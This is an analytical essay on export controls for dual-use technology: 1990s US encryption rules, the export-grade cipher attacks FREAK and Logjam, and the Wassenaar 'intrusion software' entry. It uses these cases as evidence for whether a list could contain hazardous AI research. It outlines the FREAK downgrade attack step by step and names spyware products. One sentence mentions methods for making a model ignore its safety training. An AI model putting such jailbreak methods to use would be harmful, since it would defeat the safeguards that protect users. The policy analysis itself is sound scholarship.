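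This makes a threshold unusually unsuitable for encryption. Officials can raise a limit on computing speed when computers improve and the limit starts to cover harmless machines. But a key-length limit was supposed to let the NSA break exported encryption while keeping everyone else out. Once a graduate student could break a 40-bit key in an afternoon, a 40-bit limit could no longer do that, and 56-bit keys were becoming vulnerable too.

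### The January 2000 rules

In 1999 the administration faced several pressures to loosen the controls. A bill to do so had passed through five committees of the House of Representatives, and the administration changed the rules itself before the full House could vote. Online commerce needed encryption. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, so they needed that software to be secure.

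Open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and change, had also weakened the controls. Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, explains that the old rules covered even programs that contained no encryption but were built so that someone could plug it in. Officials could do little to stop people from adding encryption to open-source programs. Diffie and Landau point out that if an operating system was exported from the United States without encryption, foreign programmers with the source code could easily add their own.

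Under the new rules, key length was no longer a major factor. Companies could export "retail" products of any strength after a single technical review, which the government was meant to finish in 30 days. A retail product was one that a company sold widely and in large volume, or gave away, without tailoring it to each customer or supporting it extensively after the sale. It also could not be meant to protect communications infrastructure. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism still required a licence. Programmers could post open-source encryption on the web if they notified the government when they posted it.

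A company could sell many non-retail encryption products to a foreign business but needed a licence to sell them to a foreign government. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes this as preserving the US government's ability to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, military organisations and "nations of concern".

Diffie and Landau think this was a clever compromise, because the NSA mainly targets national communication systems, and the government kept control over the products that protect them. Officials and exporters still argued about buyers such as a telephone company partly owned by a foreign state, which could count as a government or as a business. But a rule about buyers at least took into account who would use a cipher, which could not be learned from its function or strength.

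### Encryption products made abroad

Opponents of the controls had long argued that foreigners could buy encryption from someone else. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than DES.

The researchers started from a database that some of them had kept since 1993. They posted requests for information to mailing lists and online discussion groups, looked through trade magazines and searched the web. They also bought or downloaded some of the products and judged them about as good, on average, as American ones. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five researchers worked for a company that sold security software. These ties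 are a reason for caution about the researchers' interpretation, but less so about their count, since the report lists the products by name.

The controls also helped foreign firms win customers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, which offered banks stronger encryption than exported American browsers provided. Within about four years, Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software.

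Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise, mainly to argue against proposals to make companies build in access for the police. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter for suggestions, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products, of which 546 came from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany, the most of any foreign country. Foreign and American products were advertised as equally strong and often used the same published ciphers, and 44% of the foreign ones were free.

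The count of foreign products fell from 805 to 546, but both teams call their totals lower bounds and very few products appear in both surveys, so the fall does not mean that foreign production shrank.

The 1999 count shows that foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it, but nobody knows how many products there would have been without the controls. There could have been fewer, since firms like Brokat owed part of their business to the controls. The count also doesn't measure how many people used each product. It therefore doesn't fully support Schneier and colleagues' conclusion that the controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. Hoffman and colleagues themselves cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from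 improving its security.

### Export-grade ciphers on the web

In the 1990s, the designers of web encryption protocols included deliberately weak "export-grade" options so that American companies could ship their software abroad. Many operators left these options on after export law stopped requiring them in 2000, because the usual advice was to support every cipher in case an old browser needed it.

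In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, which exploited export-grade keys for the RSA cipher. These keys were 512 bits long, but the number is not comparable with 40 or 56, because RSA keys have to be much longer to give the same protection. Diffie and Landau equate a 64-bit key for an ordinary cipher with one of roughly 650 bits for this type. The attack worked as follows:

1. A browser asks a website for normal encryption.
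2. An attacker on the network between them changes the request into one for export-grade encryption.
3. The website sends a 512-bit key, and a bug in the browser makes it accept the key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker splits the key into its two prime factors, and can then read or alter the traffic.

According to *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), anyone with about $100 for computing time could do the last step.

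Logjam followed two months later. It was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, found that 92% of the popular sites with the export option used one of two 512-bit prime numbers. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Logjam did not need a bug in the browser. The message in which the website sends its numbers does not include whether they are export-grade, so the browser cannot detect that anyone has tampered with the request.

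Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to count the servers that still accepted export-grade RSA keys, and Adrian and colleagues did similar scans for Logjam.

| Servers using web encryption | Open to FREAK, 3 March 2015 | Open to FREAK, 10 March 2015 | Open to Logjam, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites among the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% | 3.4% |
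| All servers | 26.3% | 11.8% | Not reported |

These are shares of servers that an attacker could have exploited, not of people harmed, and FREAK also required a faulty browser. Still, the websites of the United States Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission accepted export-grade keys a week after the announcement. The share of trusted servers open to FREAK fell by 30 percentage points in that week, which suggests that hardly anyone had needed export-grade keys. By March 2016 the share was 1.8%.

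That same month, researchers disclosed a third attack, DROWN, which exploited an even older protocol, from 1995. To comply with the 40-bit limit, the protocol's export option sent all but 40 bits of each key unencrypted. According to Adrian, 22% of trusted web servers were vulnerable.

Nobody would have designed the weak options without the export rules, though programmers' bugs and operators' outdated software also contributed to these weaknesses. Adrian and colleagues note that the Logjam key sizes were meant to be breakable only by the NSA, but that two decades of better algorithms and faster computers had let many others break them.

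### Whether the controls worked

*Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley 2019) describes the controls on encryption as a failure. The government had little power over research from the start. In 1980 the Justice Department concluded that applying the munitions rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA had to settle for a voluntary scheme in which authors could send it their papers before publication, and it had received 25 by 1982. Because the published research was available abroad, foreign companies built their own versions of ciphers such as DES.

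Diffie and Landau agree that the government could not control research. But they think it did control deployment, meaning how many people used encryption, and they call its use of export rules "remarkably effective". They judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

The export limits also weakened the encryption Americans used, mostly for business reasons. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. Designers have to build security into a system from the start, which makes it expensive to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. Foreign customers would also know they were getting the worse version. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere, even though no law limited the encryption Americans could use at home. Some firms did pay for two versions, including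 Netscape, which kept a 128-bit browser for the American market.

Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and spent years opposing the controls, so he had no obvious reason to credit the NSA with success. However, the claim that the rules weakened security at home was also one of the opponents' best arguments. Diffie and Landau offer no measurements that separate the effect of the rules from other causes, and they name two others. Encryption was hard to build into communication systems, and it was of little use to a buyer until most other people had it. The controls probably still slowed deployment.

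These two verdicts differ mainly because they are based on different aims for the controls. If the aim was to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption, the 1999 survey alone shows that the controls had failed by then. But officials mostly wanted to keep reading foreign messages, which did not require stopping everyone from using strong encryption.

It seems fairest to judge a list first by whether it achieved its purpose, and then by whether the result justified the harm it caused. The encryption controls achieved their purpose reasonably well until the 1990s. The best evidence on whether they justified the harm is a 1996 study by the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. Its panel had sixteen members, many of them former officials, and thirteen had security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the panel to side with the government, but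 it concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended loosening the controls gradually. The FREAK and Logjam attacks later added to the harm from the controls.

Slowing deployment helps when the harm grows with the number of users, as it did for the NSA. It helps much less when one capable person with the method can do most of the damage, because the list fails as soon as that person has a copy. The encryption record is therefore weak evidence that a list could keep a hazardous AI method from spreading among researchers. It is better evidence that a list could slow the method's use in products, especially if a few large companies make those products and want to sell them abroad.

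### What is still controlled

The American control list and the Wassenaar list still cover ordinary encryption products with keys longer than 56 bits, which now includes practically everything on sale. The American rules nevertheless allow most of these exports. Companies can send mass-market products to most countries without a licence, and licence exceptions cover many other products, in some cases after a technical review. Exporters still need licences for embargoed countries and for selling certain products, such as high-capacity network equipment, to many foreign governments. The government uses the listing largely to find out what companies are selling and to keep some control over the sales that worry it most.

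The rules for open-source code have loosened further. Diffie and Landau objected that requiring programmers to notify the government served little purpose, since the intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway. In March 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped this requirement for published source code that uses standard encryption. Programmers must still email the bureau and the NSA if their code uses "non-standard cryptography", which means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The export rules then no longer apply to the published code, so a student who wanted to post a new cipher like Snuffle today would have to send at most an email.

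## The 2013 definition of intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added another kind of code, "intrusion software", to their common list, and again they defined it by what it does. The term covers programs that get past a device's protections to take data from it or make it run outside instructions. Wolf (2016), then in charge of export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* that no export control group had tried to cover offensive hacking tools before.

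### The spyware trade behind the entry

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives from the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them equipment for censorship and surveillance. *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson, 2015), a joint submission by the computer scientist Collin Anderson, Human Rights Watch and four other groups, traces the new controls to these sales. The French and British governments proposed the controls.

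The best-known sellers were FinFisher, formerly part of the Gamma Group, and Hacking Team, an Italian company. Their products infected a phone or computer and secretly copied its owner's messages and files. Both companies said they sold only to governments. Documents leaked from Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that its clients included Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan.

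Strong encryption had helped to create this market. Hacking Team told governments that police should respond to criminals' use of encryption with spyware, which can read a message on the device itself. Some spyware also contained encryption, and Britain reportedly used its encryption controls to require licences for FinFisher in 2012, according to Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a study for the digital rights group Access Now. But those controls covered FinFisher because it contained encryption, as banking software and web browsers also do, so there was a good case for an entry about spyware itself.

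### How the definition works

A program counts as intrusion software if it passes two tests:

1. Someone has "specially designed or modified" it to avoid detection by "monitoring tools" or to defeat "protective countermeasures".
2. It extracts or modifies data on a device, or it changes the "standard execution path" of a program to allow "externally provided instructions" to run.

Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. The definition gives three examples of protective countermeasures. Data execution prevention stops a computer from running stored data as if it were a program. Address space layout randomisation scatters the parts of a program around the computer's memory, so an attacker cannot predict where they are. Sandboxing confines a program to a small part of the system.

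A program's execution path is the sequence of instructions it carries out. An attacker who finds a flaw in a web browser may be able to change the browser's execution path so that it runs the attacker's code instead of displaying a page. Security researchers call code that uses a flaw in this way an exploit.

The states excluded several kinds of product, including debuggers, which programmers use to find errors, and tools for working out how a finished program functions. They also excluded copy-protection software and programs that owners install to track lost devices. Most of the list's other entries for computers depend on a measure of performance, but this one has no threshold, so its scope depends entirely on the description of what the software does.

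### Controls on the tools around the spyware

Entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 cover equipment and programs "specially designed or modified" for the "generation", "operation" or "delivery" of intrusion software, or "communication with" it. Entry 4.E.1.c controls the technology, or know-how, for developing intrusion software, but the states did not control the software itself.

Wolf explains that anyone with an infected computer could otherwise unknowingly become an exporter, for instance by forwarding an infected email abroad. According to Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, the drafters also wanted researchers and antivirus companies to be able to exchange samples of malware (malicious software).

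Two general exemptions narrowed the controls further. One covers software that anyone can get freely or buy at ordinary retail, provided it does not need substantial support from the seller. The other is the usual exemption for basic research and published work.

Anderson tested the entry against FinFisher's and Hacking Team's catalogues and manuals, which activists had made public in 2014. In the table, RCS stands for Hacking Team's Remote Control System.

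| Product | Purpose | Anderson's reading |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy, RCS | Spy on an infected device | Intrusion software, so not controlled |
| FinSpy Agent, RCS Console | Let the customer manage targets and view the collected data | Controlled, for "operation" |
| FinSpy Master, RCS Server | Gather data from infected devices | Controlled, for "communication" |
| FinFly Web | Infects visitors through fake websites | Controlled, for "delivery" |
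| FinFly ISP, Network Injector | Insert spyware into files as people download them | Controlled, for "delivery" |
| Metasploit | Tests a network's defences by attacking it | Exempt, because it is publicly available |
| DarkComet, Blackshades | Retail spyware | Exempt, because anyone can buy it |

On this reading, the two-step structure does what its drafters wanted. A researcher can send a copy of FinSpy to an antivirus company without a licence, but FinFisher needs a licence to sell a government the system that makes FinSpy useful. Such sales are also hard to hide, because they involve a lot of work with the customer. A contract for an unnamed customer in Oman included 45 billable days of network analysis, installation and training on site. Turkmenistan's system could reach every internet user in the country.

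The retail exemption leaves out some spyware that governments use. FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per target, while Blackshades cost $40 for unlimited use. Anderson acknowledges that attackers linked to states had used both Blackshades and DarkComet against dissidents. He thinks these products worked mainly because the attackers were persistent and their victims had poor security. He may be right, but the entry was supposed to protect those victims.

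It was also unclear whether the entry covered businesses that sell only exploits. Wolf, an official who had to apply the entry, lists the French exploit seller Vupen among the companies whose products the controls were meant to cover. Anderson, an expert who supported the entry, thinks exploits fall outside it because they neither administer spyware nor deliver it by themselves.

### Ordinary techniques that fit the words

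Sergey Bratus, a security researcher at Dartmouth College, thought the definition described ordinary programming. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of "Intrusion Software" and "Controlled Items"* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) compared its wording with everyday programming techniques. Bratus and others added more examples in later papers.

| Technique | What it is for | Words that may cover it |
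|---|---|---|
| Hooking | Watching, debugging or extending a program by intercepting its functions | Changes the "standard execution path" |
| Hot patching | Repairing a server while it keeps running | Finds what layout randomisation has scattered, so may "defeat" a countermeasure, then changes the "standard execution path" |
| Updating by a third party | Keeping old software safe after its maker stops supporting it | "Delivery" of code that gets past the old software's protection against tampering |
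| Penetration testing | Attacking a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses | "Generation", "operation" and "delivery" |
| Malware sandboxing | Running captured malware in a sealed environment to study it | "Communication with" intrusion software |
| Automatic exploit generation | Proving which flaws are dangerous so that developers can fix them first | "Generation" |

Hooking is the weakest example in the table, although Bratus and his co-authors give it the most space. They discuss Detours, a Microsoft library that developers use to monitor and repair programs and that malware authors also use. Detours passes the second test because it changes a program's execution path, but it passes the first only if someone designed or modified it to avoid detection or defeat a countermeasure. Microsoft has also released Detours, so the exemption for publicly available software may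 cover it.

Automatic updating is harder to classify. The Commerce Department said that the entry did not cover ordinary updaters, because they work with a system's protections instead of defeating them. Bratus (2015) replied in a public comment on the American rule that this reasoning fails for updates from anyone other than the original maker. Power companies and banks run some programs for twenty years or more, often long after the maker has stopped supporting them. Someone else must then supply the repairs, and the repair tool may have to bypass protections that the maker built in.

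Penetration testing fits the definition best. A tester has to do what an attacker would do, including avoiding detection and taking control of machines, or the test will not reveal much. The only difference is the client's consent, which the definition does not mention. Free testing tools are exempt, but an advanced tool sold only to selected customers may not be.

Experts also reached opposite conclusions from the same wording. BlackIce, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. Bratus argues that the controls would have covered its installer, but Anderson lists BlackIce among the products they do not cover.

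### Free exploits and controlled explanations

Wolf's department, Commerce, worried most about the technology entry. In its published answers to common questions, which Bratus quotes, the department said that a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to send unpublished information about how to develop the exploit. This reversed the rule in Karn's case, where the printed book could be exported freely but the disk of code could not.

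Security researchers need the explanation at least as much as the code. A software company that receives only a sample exploit has to figure out for itself why the exploit works. Bratus warns that the company may then block that one sample without fixing the underlying flaw.

The publication exclusion made the problem worse. Commerce said that technical information sent to a manufacturer was exempt if the sender understood that the information would become public. But researchers often keep the details of a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it, and they sometimes never publish flaws in industrial systems that are hard to repair. Under the rule, someone who reported a flaw only to a foreign manufacturer might need a licence.

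The boundary between intrusion software and the tools that produce it is also unclear. Just Security, a law and policy website, asked whether a program that hides on a computer is separate from the code that installs it. Bratus and his co-authors point out that programmers constantly move functions out of individual programs and into shared tools that can generate the same code automatically. An uncontrolled exploit could therefore become part of a controlled tool just because a programmer had organised the work better. Similarly, under Commerce's answers, each exploit in a toolkit could be exported without a licence, but the toolkit needed one if it was designed to generate intrusion software.

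### Bratus's "intent fallacy"

In December 2015, Bratus raised a more basic objection in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*. The drafters had tried to describe a technical capability without referring to how anyone meant to use it. Bratus argues that they failed, because the phrase "standard execution path" depends on what the programmers intended.

He argues that a computer carries out whatever instructions it reaches, and nothing in those instructions marks some paths as standard. The standard path can't be defined as what a program does most of the time, because programs also have to handle rare events correctly, and many contain old features that hardly anyone uses. That leaves what the programmers wanted, and there is no general way to recover that from the code. Programmers themselves often disagree about whether some behaviour is a flaw or a feature. If a machine could reliably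 tell intended from unintended behaviour, finding security flaws would be simple and nobody would need the controls.

The definition therefore in effect describes intrusion software as software that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend. Most repairs also fit that description, since they change what the program does and often have to work on software that was never designed to accept them.

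Bratus does not think the first test helps, because defenders also have to defeat protections. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, uses protective measures to prevent its removal. Cisco released a tool that used a flaw in one such program, TeslaCrypt, to recover victims' files, and Bratus argues that the tool met every part of the definition. Some antivirus products also hide deep inside the operating system, much as malware does.

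This is a strong argument against defining dangerous software by technique, but it does not show that spyware and security products are indistinguishable. Anderson found it easy to separate FinFisher's and Hacking Team's products from security testing tools, because the two companies' products had no conceivable use in protecting a network. But he relied partly on sales brochures, prices and customer lists, which are evidence about the seller and the buyer.

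The critics' proposed replacements also depend on facts that are not in the code. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, proposed controlling "exfiltration software", which sends data out of a device without informed permission from its user or administrator. In *Rethinking Intrusion Software*, four Microsoft employees (Goodwin, Griffin and colleagues, 2016) proposed controlling products that break into a system, evade analysis and allow further access or destruction, with exemptions for work done with informed consent, non-commercial use and sales below $1 million. Anderson and the groups that wrote with him asked Commerce to apply the entry on know-how only to transfers to government users or for military or police purposes, much as the 2000 encryption rules had singled out foreign governments.

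All these proposals would fit the original problem better than a purely technical test, but they would be harder to apply because an official would have to establish who had consented or who the real customer was. Someone drafting a list of hazardous AI research would face the same choice over methods for making a model ignore its safety training, which developers use to find weaknesses and attackers use to exploit them.

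### The drafters' reply

The drafters answered some of these objections early. Privacy International, which had campaigned for controls on spyware, spoke to government and technical experts who had helped to write and negotiate the text. These experts said they had never meant to cover legitimate research tools. They saw the words "specially designed" as the main safeguard, since a tool that merely could help to deliver spyware would not qualify. They also thought the controls did not cover exploits, reports of flaws or software for unlocking iPhones. Privacy International still thought the controls might cover commercial penetration testing products.

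The drafters' account is believable. They left malware samples uncontrolled for the benefit of researchers, and Britain was spending £860 million over five years on its cyber security programme, so it had little reason to impose heavy licensing on the same industry. But the countries applying the entry had to work from its text, and Privacy International notes that the phrase "specially designed" had already confused exporters. Privacy International was somewhat reassured that prosecutors could decide not to pursue a case, but that discretion does little to help a researcher who wants to know beforehand whether a project is legal.

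### The American proposal of May 2015

Most Wassenaar members put the new entry into their own law before the United States did. While Commerce was drafting its version, officials became concerned that the know-how entry might harm the country's cyber defences. In May 2015 they published a proposed rule and asked for comments. Van Diepen (2016), a State Department official, told Congress that the government usually issues Wassenaar controls as final rules instead.

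The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), was broader than the Wassenaar text in some ways. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada and withdrawn the usual exemption for mass-market software. It explicitly covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally have refused a licence for any product that had features for hiding deep inside a system or "zero-day" capability, meaning that it could exploit a flaw before the software's maker had a fix ready.

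The bureau expected the burden to be modest. It believed that most of these products already fell under the encryption controls, and it planned to issue broad licences to some kinds of customer. It promised to look favourably on exports to many American subsidiaries abroad and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and it asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research and testing.

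The usual exclusions for research would have protected security researchers less than most scientists. Bratus said that manufacturers often make researchers sign confidentiality agreements before letting them examine a product, and that his group could not have done its work on electricity grid devices without signing one. Researchers who sign these agreements can lose the exclusion for fundamental research. Many of his graduate students were foreign nationals, so even discussing an unpublished flaw with them in his laboratory could have been a deemed export.

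Critics blamed both the American drafting and the international text. EFF argued that the British version did not affect phone unlocking or reports of flaws, while the American one might. But Goodwin and colleagues, citing Britain's official guidance, warned that sharing tools within a multinational company, or paying foreign researchers for reports of flaws, could require a licence in countries that had already adopted the entry.

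The bureau received 264 comments, according to the House Oversight Committee, and Wolf said that virtually all of them were negative. He sorted the objections into three groups:

- The definition was too broad and covered tools for analysing malware and repairing infected systems.
- Companies would need licences for routine security testing that their clients had authorised.
- Controls on know-how could cripple research, because investigating a flaw often requires a detailed exchange with experts in several countries.

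Some critics supported the rule's aims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) told the bureau that ample evidence showed Western technology helping authoritarian governments abuse human rights. But it thought the proposal was vague and probably unconstitutional, and cited Fletcher's opinion in Bernstein's case. It also pointed out that the bureau had needed to publish answers to 32 questions about what the rule meant.

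More than a hundred members of Congress also asked the White House to intervene, according to Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software*. In January 2016 Wolf said that Commerce would not adopt the rule as proposed. On 29 February Langevin told the House of Representatives that the Obama administration had decided to renegotiate the international controls themselves (Langevin, 2016, *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*).

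### Predicted and documented effects on research

Most of the evidence from 2015 consists of predictions. Martin and Willis (2015), a lawyer and a security specialist at Google, wrote that the American rule would force the company to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences. Google had paid researchers around the world more than $4 million for reporting flaws, and its employees discussed those flaws across borders in emails, instant messages and bug-tracking systems. Martin and Willis assumed that much of this traffic would need a licence, although the bureau had said that information about a flaw and its causes would not. The rule never took effect, so this disagreement was never settled.

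Countries that adopted the entry do not seem to have received large numbers of license applications. Goodwin and colleagues reported in 2016 that some governments had granted broad exceptions, while others had no clear system for enforcing the controls and saw little or no licensing. This suggests that the entry was less of a burden in practice than its wording implied. But a low number of applications does not show that researchers were unaffected. Some may not have known about the rule, and others may have dropped a project without telling a licensing office.

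In two cases from 2015, people changed what they did because of the controls. One involves Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo that pays researchers to break into popular phones. Hewlett-Packard (HP) had sponsored the sister contest in Vancouver that spring through its Zero Day Initiative, a team that buys information about flaws and passes it to the manufacturers. That September the event's organiser, Ruiu (2015), announced in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* that HP would not take part in Tokyo because it was worried about Japan's version of the controls. Ruiu planned to hold the contest anyway and was looking for new sponsors.

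HP gave the same reason in a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, blaming "the complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". At the contest, details of each flaw pass from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer almost at once, so there is no time to wait for a licensing decision. An HP manager told the security news site Threatpost that the company had found no clear way to handle these transfers in Japan. Ruiu said HP had spent $1 million on legal advice, a figure the manager would not confirm. Both said Canada's rules were much clearer, and HP still planned to return to Vancouver the next spring. The case is therefore good evidence that unclear national rules deterred a large company with its own lawyers, but weaker evidence that the Wassenaar text alone was enough.

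HP's team interpreted the controls broadly. Before the Vancouver contest, it warned entrants that "exploits are export controlled items", according to an email quoted in Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015*. According to the drafters, the controls left exploits out.

The other case concerns Grant Wilcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University in England. His dissertation examined ways around EMET, a free Microsoft program that protects Windows computers from attack, and he wrote three exploits to test it. In July 2015 he published the dissertation without the pages describing the exploits. The Register's headline, *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015), mentions only export controls, but Wilcox cited both the Wassenaar Arrangement and his university's ethics board.

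The board may have influenced the cuts more than the export rules did. Wilcox told Threatpost that he had considered releasing the code openly, which would not have broken the rules. The board stopped him because the university did not allow students to publish exploits, and he could have lost his degree. He thought the board might have decided the same way even if it had understood the controls better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also believed that the control lists did not require the cuts.

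The controls probably did stop Wilcox from getting help. Only one of his exploits got past all of EMET's protections, and he wrote that experts abroad would have given him useful advice. He was afraid of breaking British law, so he did not send them the code, although according to the drafters the exploits themselves needed no licence. When he asked the tax and customs authority what he was allowed to do, it referred him to another department.

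Threatpost described the dissertation as one of the few publicly reported casualties of the controls. The Electronic Frontier Foundation called it one example among many but named no others in its comment to the bureau. The two cases show that a sponsor and a student held back because of doubts about what the entry covered. However, one case has another explanation, and two cases are not enough to show how much research the entry deterred.

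The effect on the Tokyo contest did not last. *Welcome to Mobile Pwn2Own 2017* (Childs, 2017) reported for the Zero Day Initiative from that year's event in Tokyo, which offered more than $500,000 in prizes. This was in October, two months before *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) described amendments meant to protect such work, so the team had found a way to hold the contest under the old wording.

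## Amendments to the intrusion software entry and the spyware trade

At their December 2016 and December 2017 meetings, the Wassenaar states narrowed the controls on tools and know-how related to intrusion software but did not change the definition of intrusion software. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) quotes a March 2016 letter in which Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States had proposed removing the control on know-how for developing intrusion software. But SecurityWeek reported that the December 2016 meeting accepted only minor rewording. The members agreed to exemptions in December 2017.

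### What the amendments changed

The 2013 text covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, while the amended text covers products for its "command and control". The change addressed security companies' complaints that the entry was too broad. An analyst who runs captured malware in a sealed environment may need to communicate with it, but doesn't usually direct it.

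The states probably made this change in December 2016, although the Bureau of Industry and Security and Hinck's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018) date it to December 2017. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* from February 2017 lists an amendment to the opening words of both the equipment and the software entry, while its December 2017 summary lists only a new note to the software entry.

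The narrower wording may also have removed some spyware products from the entry. FinFisher's FinSpy Master server gathers data from infected devices, so the earlier words "communication with" covered it. A server that only receives data arguably doesn't command anything. The gap is probably small, because a customer also needs software to choose targets and send the spyware commands, and the entry still covers that software.

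The 2017 amendments also exempted basic software updates. According to *Export Controls* (2017), a summary by the law firm Dechert, the update must work only with permission from the system's owner or administrator, and it must not install intrusion software or tools for controlling such software. This partly answers Bratus's objection about old programs that someone other than the original maker has to repair, because the owner's permission is enough. A repair tool that does more than a basic update may still fall under the entry.

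The most important exemption for researchers covers know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it.

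Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who took part in the talks as a technical expert, explained the need for this change in The Hill article *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. She wrote that export paperwork under the old wording could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. She also expected the change to help defenders who share command-and-control software while taking down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The amended text only partly supports this expectation, because the exemption covers know-how but not software.

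Researchers who study attacks in general, without a particular flaw to fix, gained little from the amendments. So did penetration testers, who have to deliver and control intrusion software to do their job. Hinck thought it unclear how the new language helped legitimate tools with uses other than disclosure or incident response. Bratus's basic objection also still applies, because the states kept the phrase "standard execution path".

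### The American rule and its licence exception

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its second attempt at an American rule, *Information Security Controls* (2021), in October 2021. The rule drew only 12 comments. It took effect on 7 March 2022, and the bureau revised it slightly that May. By Moussouris's account, every other member had put the entry into national law before the end of 2017.

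The rule adopts the Wassenaar controls, but License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets exporters make most exports without applying for a licence if they meet its conditions. The bureau said it created ACE to avoid impeding legitimate security research and incident response.

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 1,010 shipments a year under the new intrusion software entries to qualify for ACE, and only 50 to need a licence. It added 120 shipments under older entries, which made 170 new applications a year. It estimated the total cost at $2,520, assuming each application took about half an hour at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and it does leave out what is probably the main expense, working out whether an export needs a licence. Still, 170 is far fewer than the thousands of applications Google had predicted it alone would have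 to make under the 2015 proposal.

### One researcher's finding

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router. She writes an exploit to prove that the flaw is dangerous, notes on how to develop similar exploits, and a tool that generates and delivers them.

She can report the flaw to the manufacturer and include the exploit, because the entries control neither. Her notes count as controlled know-how, but the exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that the exemption applies even if nobody intends to publish the information, which the 2015 proposal had left unclear.

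The exemption no longer helps her if the recipient has no part in the repair, and it never covers the tool. For those exports she has to rely on ACE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) Flowchart* takes exporters through the following tests:

1. **Destination.** She cannot use ACE for countries under the strictest American embargoes, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea.
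2. **Recipient.** She generally needs a licence for government recipients in "Country Group D", a broad set of countries of concern that includes China and Israel. In a smaller set, which also includes China, she needs one for private recipients too. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and American subsidiaries are exempt from this, and so are recipients who need the item to fix a flaw or respond to an attack.
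3. **Known use.** She cannot use ACE if she knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

| What she shares | Recipient | Does she need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | The Chinese manufacturer | No, the entries leave out exploits |
| Notes | The Chinese manufacturer, to fix the flaw | No, the disclosure exemption applies |
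| Notes | A Chinese student in her own laboratory | No, ACE applies |
| Notes | A researcher at a German company | No, ACE applies |
| Notes | A private researcher in China with no part in the repair | Yes, unless the work qualifies as fundamental research |
| Tool | A bank in China | No, ACE applies |
| Tool | The Chinese police | Yes |
| Tool | A German company that she knows will attack a rival with it | Yes |

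Bratus had raised the difficulty of discussing unpublished flaws with foreign graduate students. The licence exception ACE removes that difficulty, though a Chinese student would still need a licence if he were acting for his government.

Many penetration testing products contain encryption, and the older encryption controls take precedence over the new ones. An exporter could therefore have avoided the known-use test by adding encryption to a hacking tool and using the encryption exception. The bureau closed this loophole in May 2022 by adding the same test to the encryption exception (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022, *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*).

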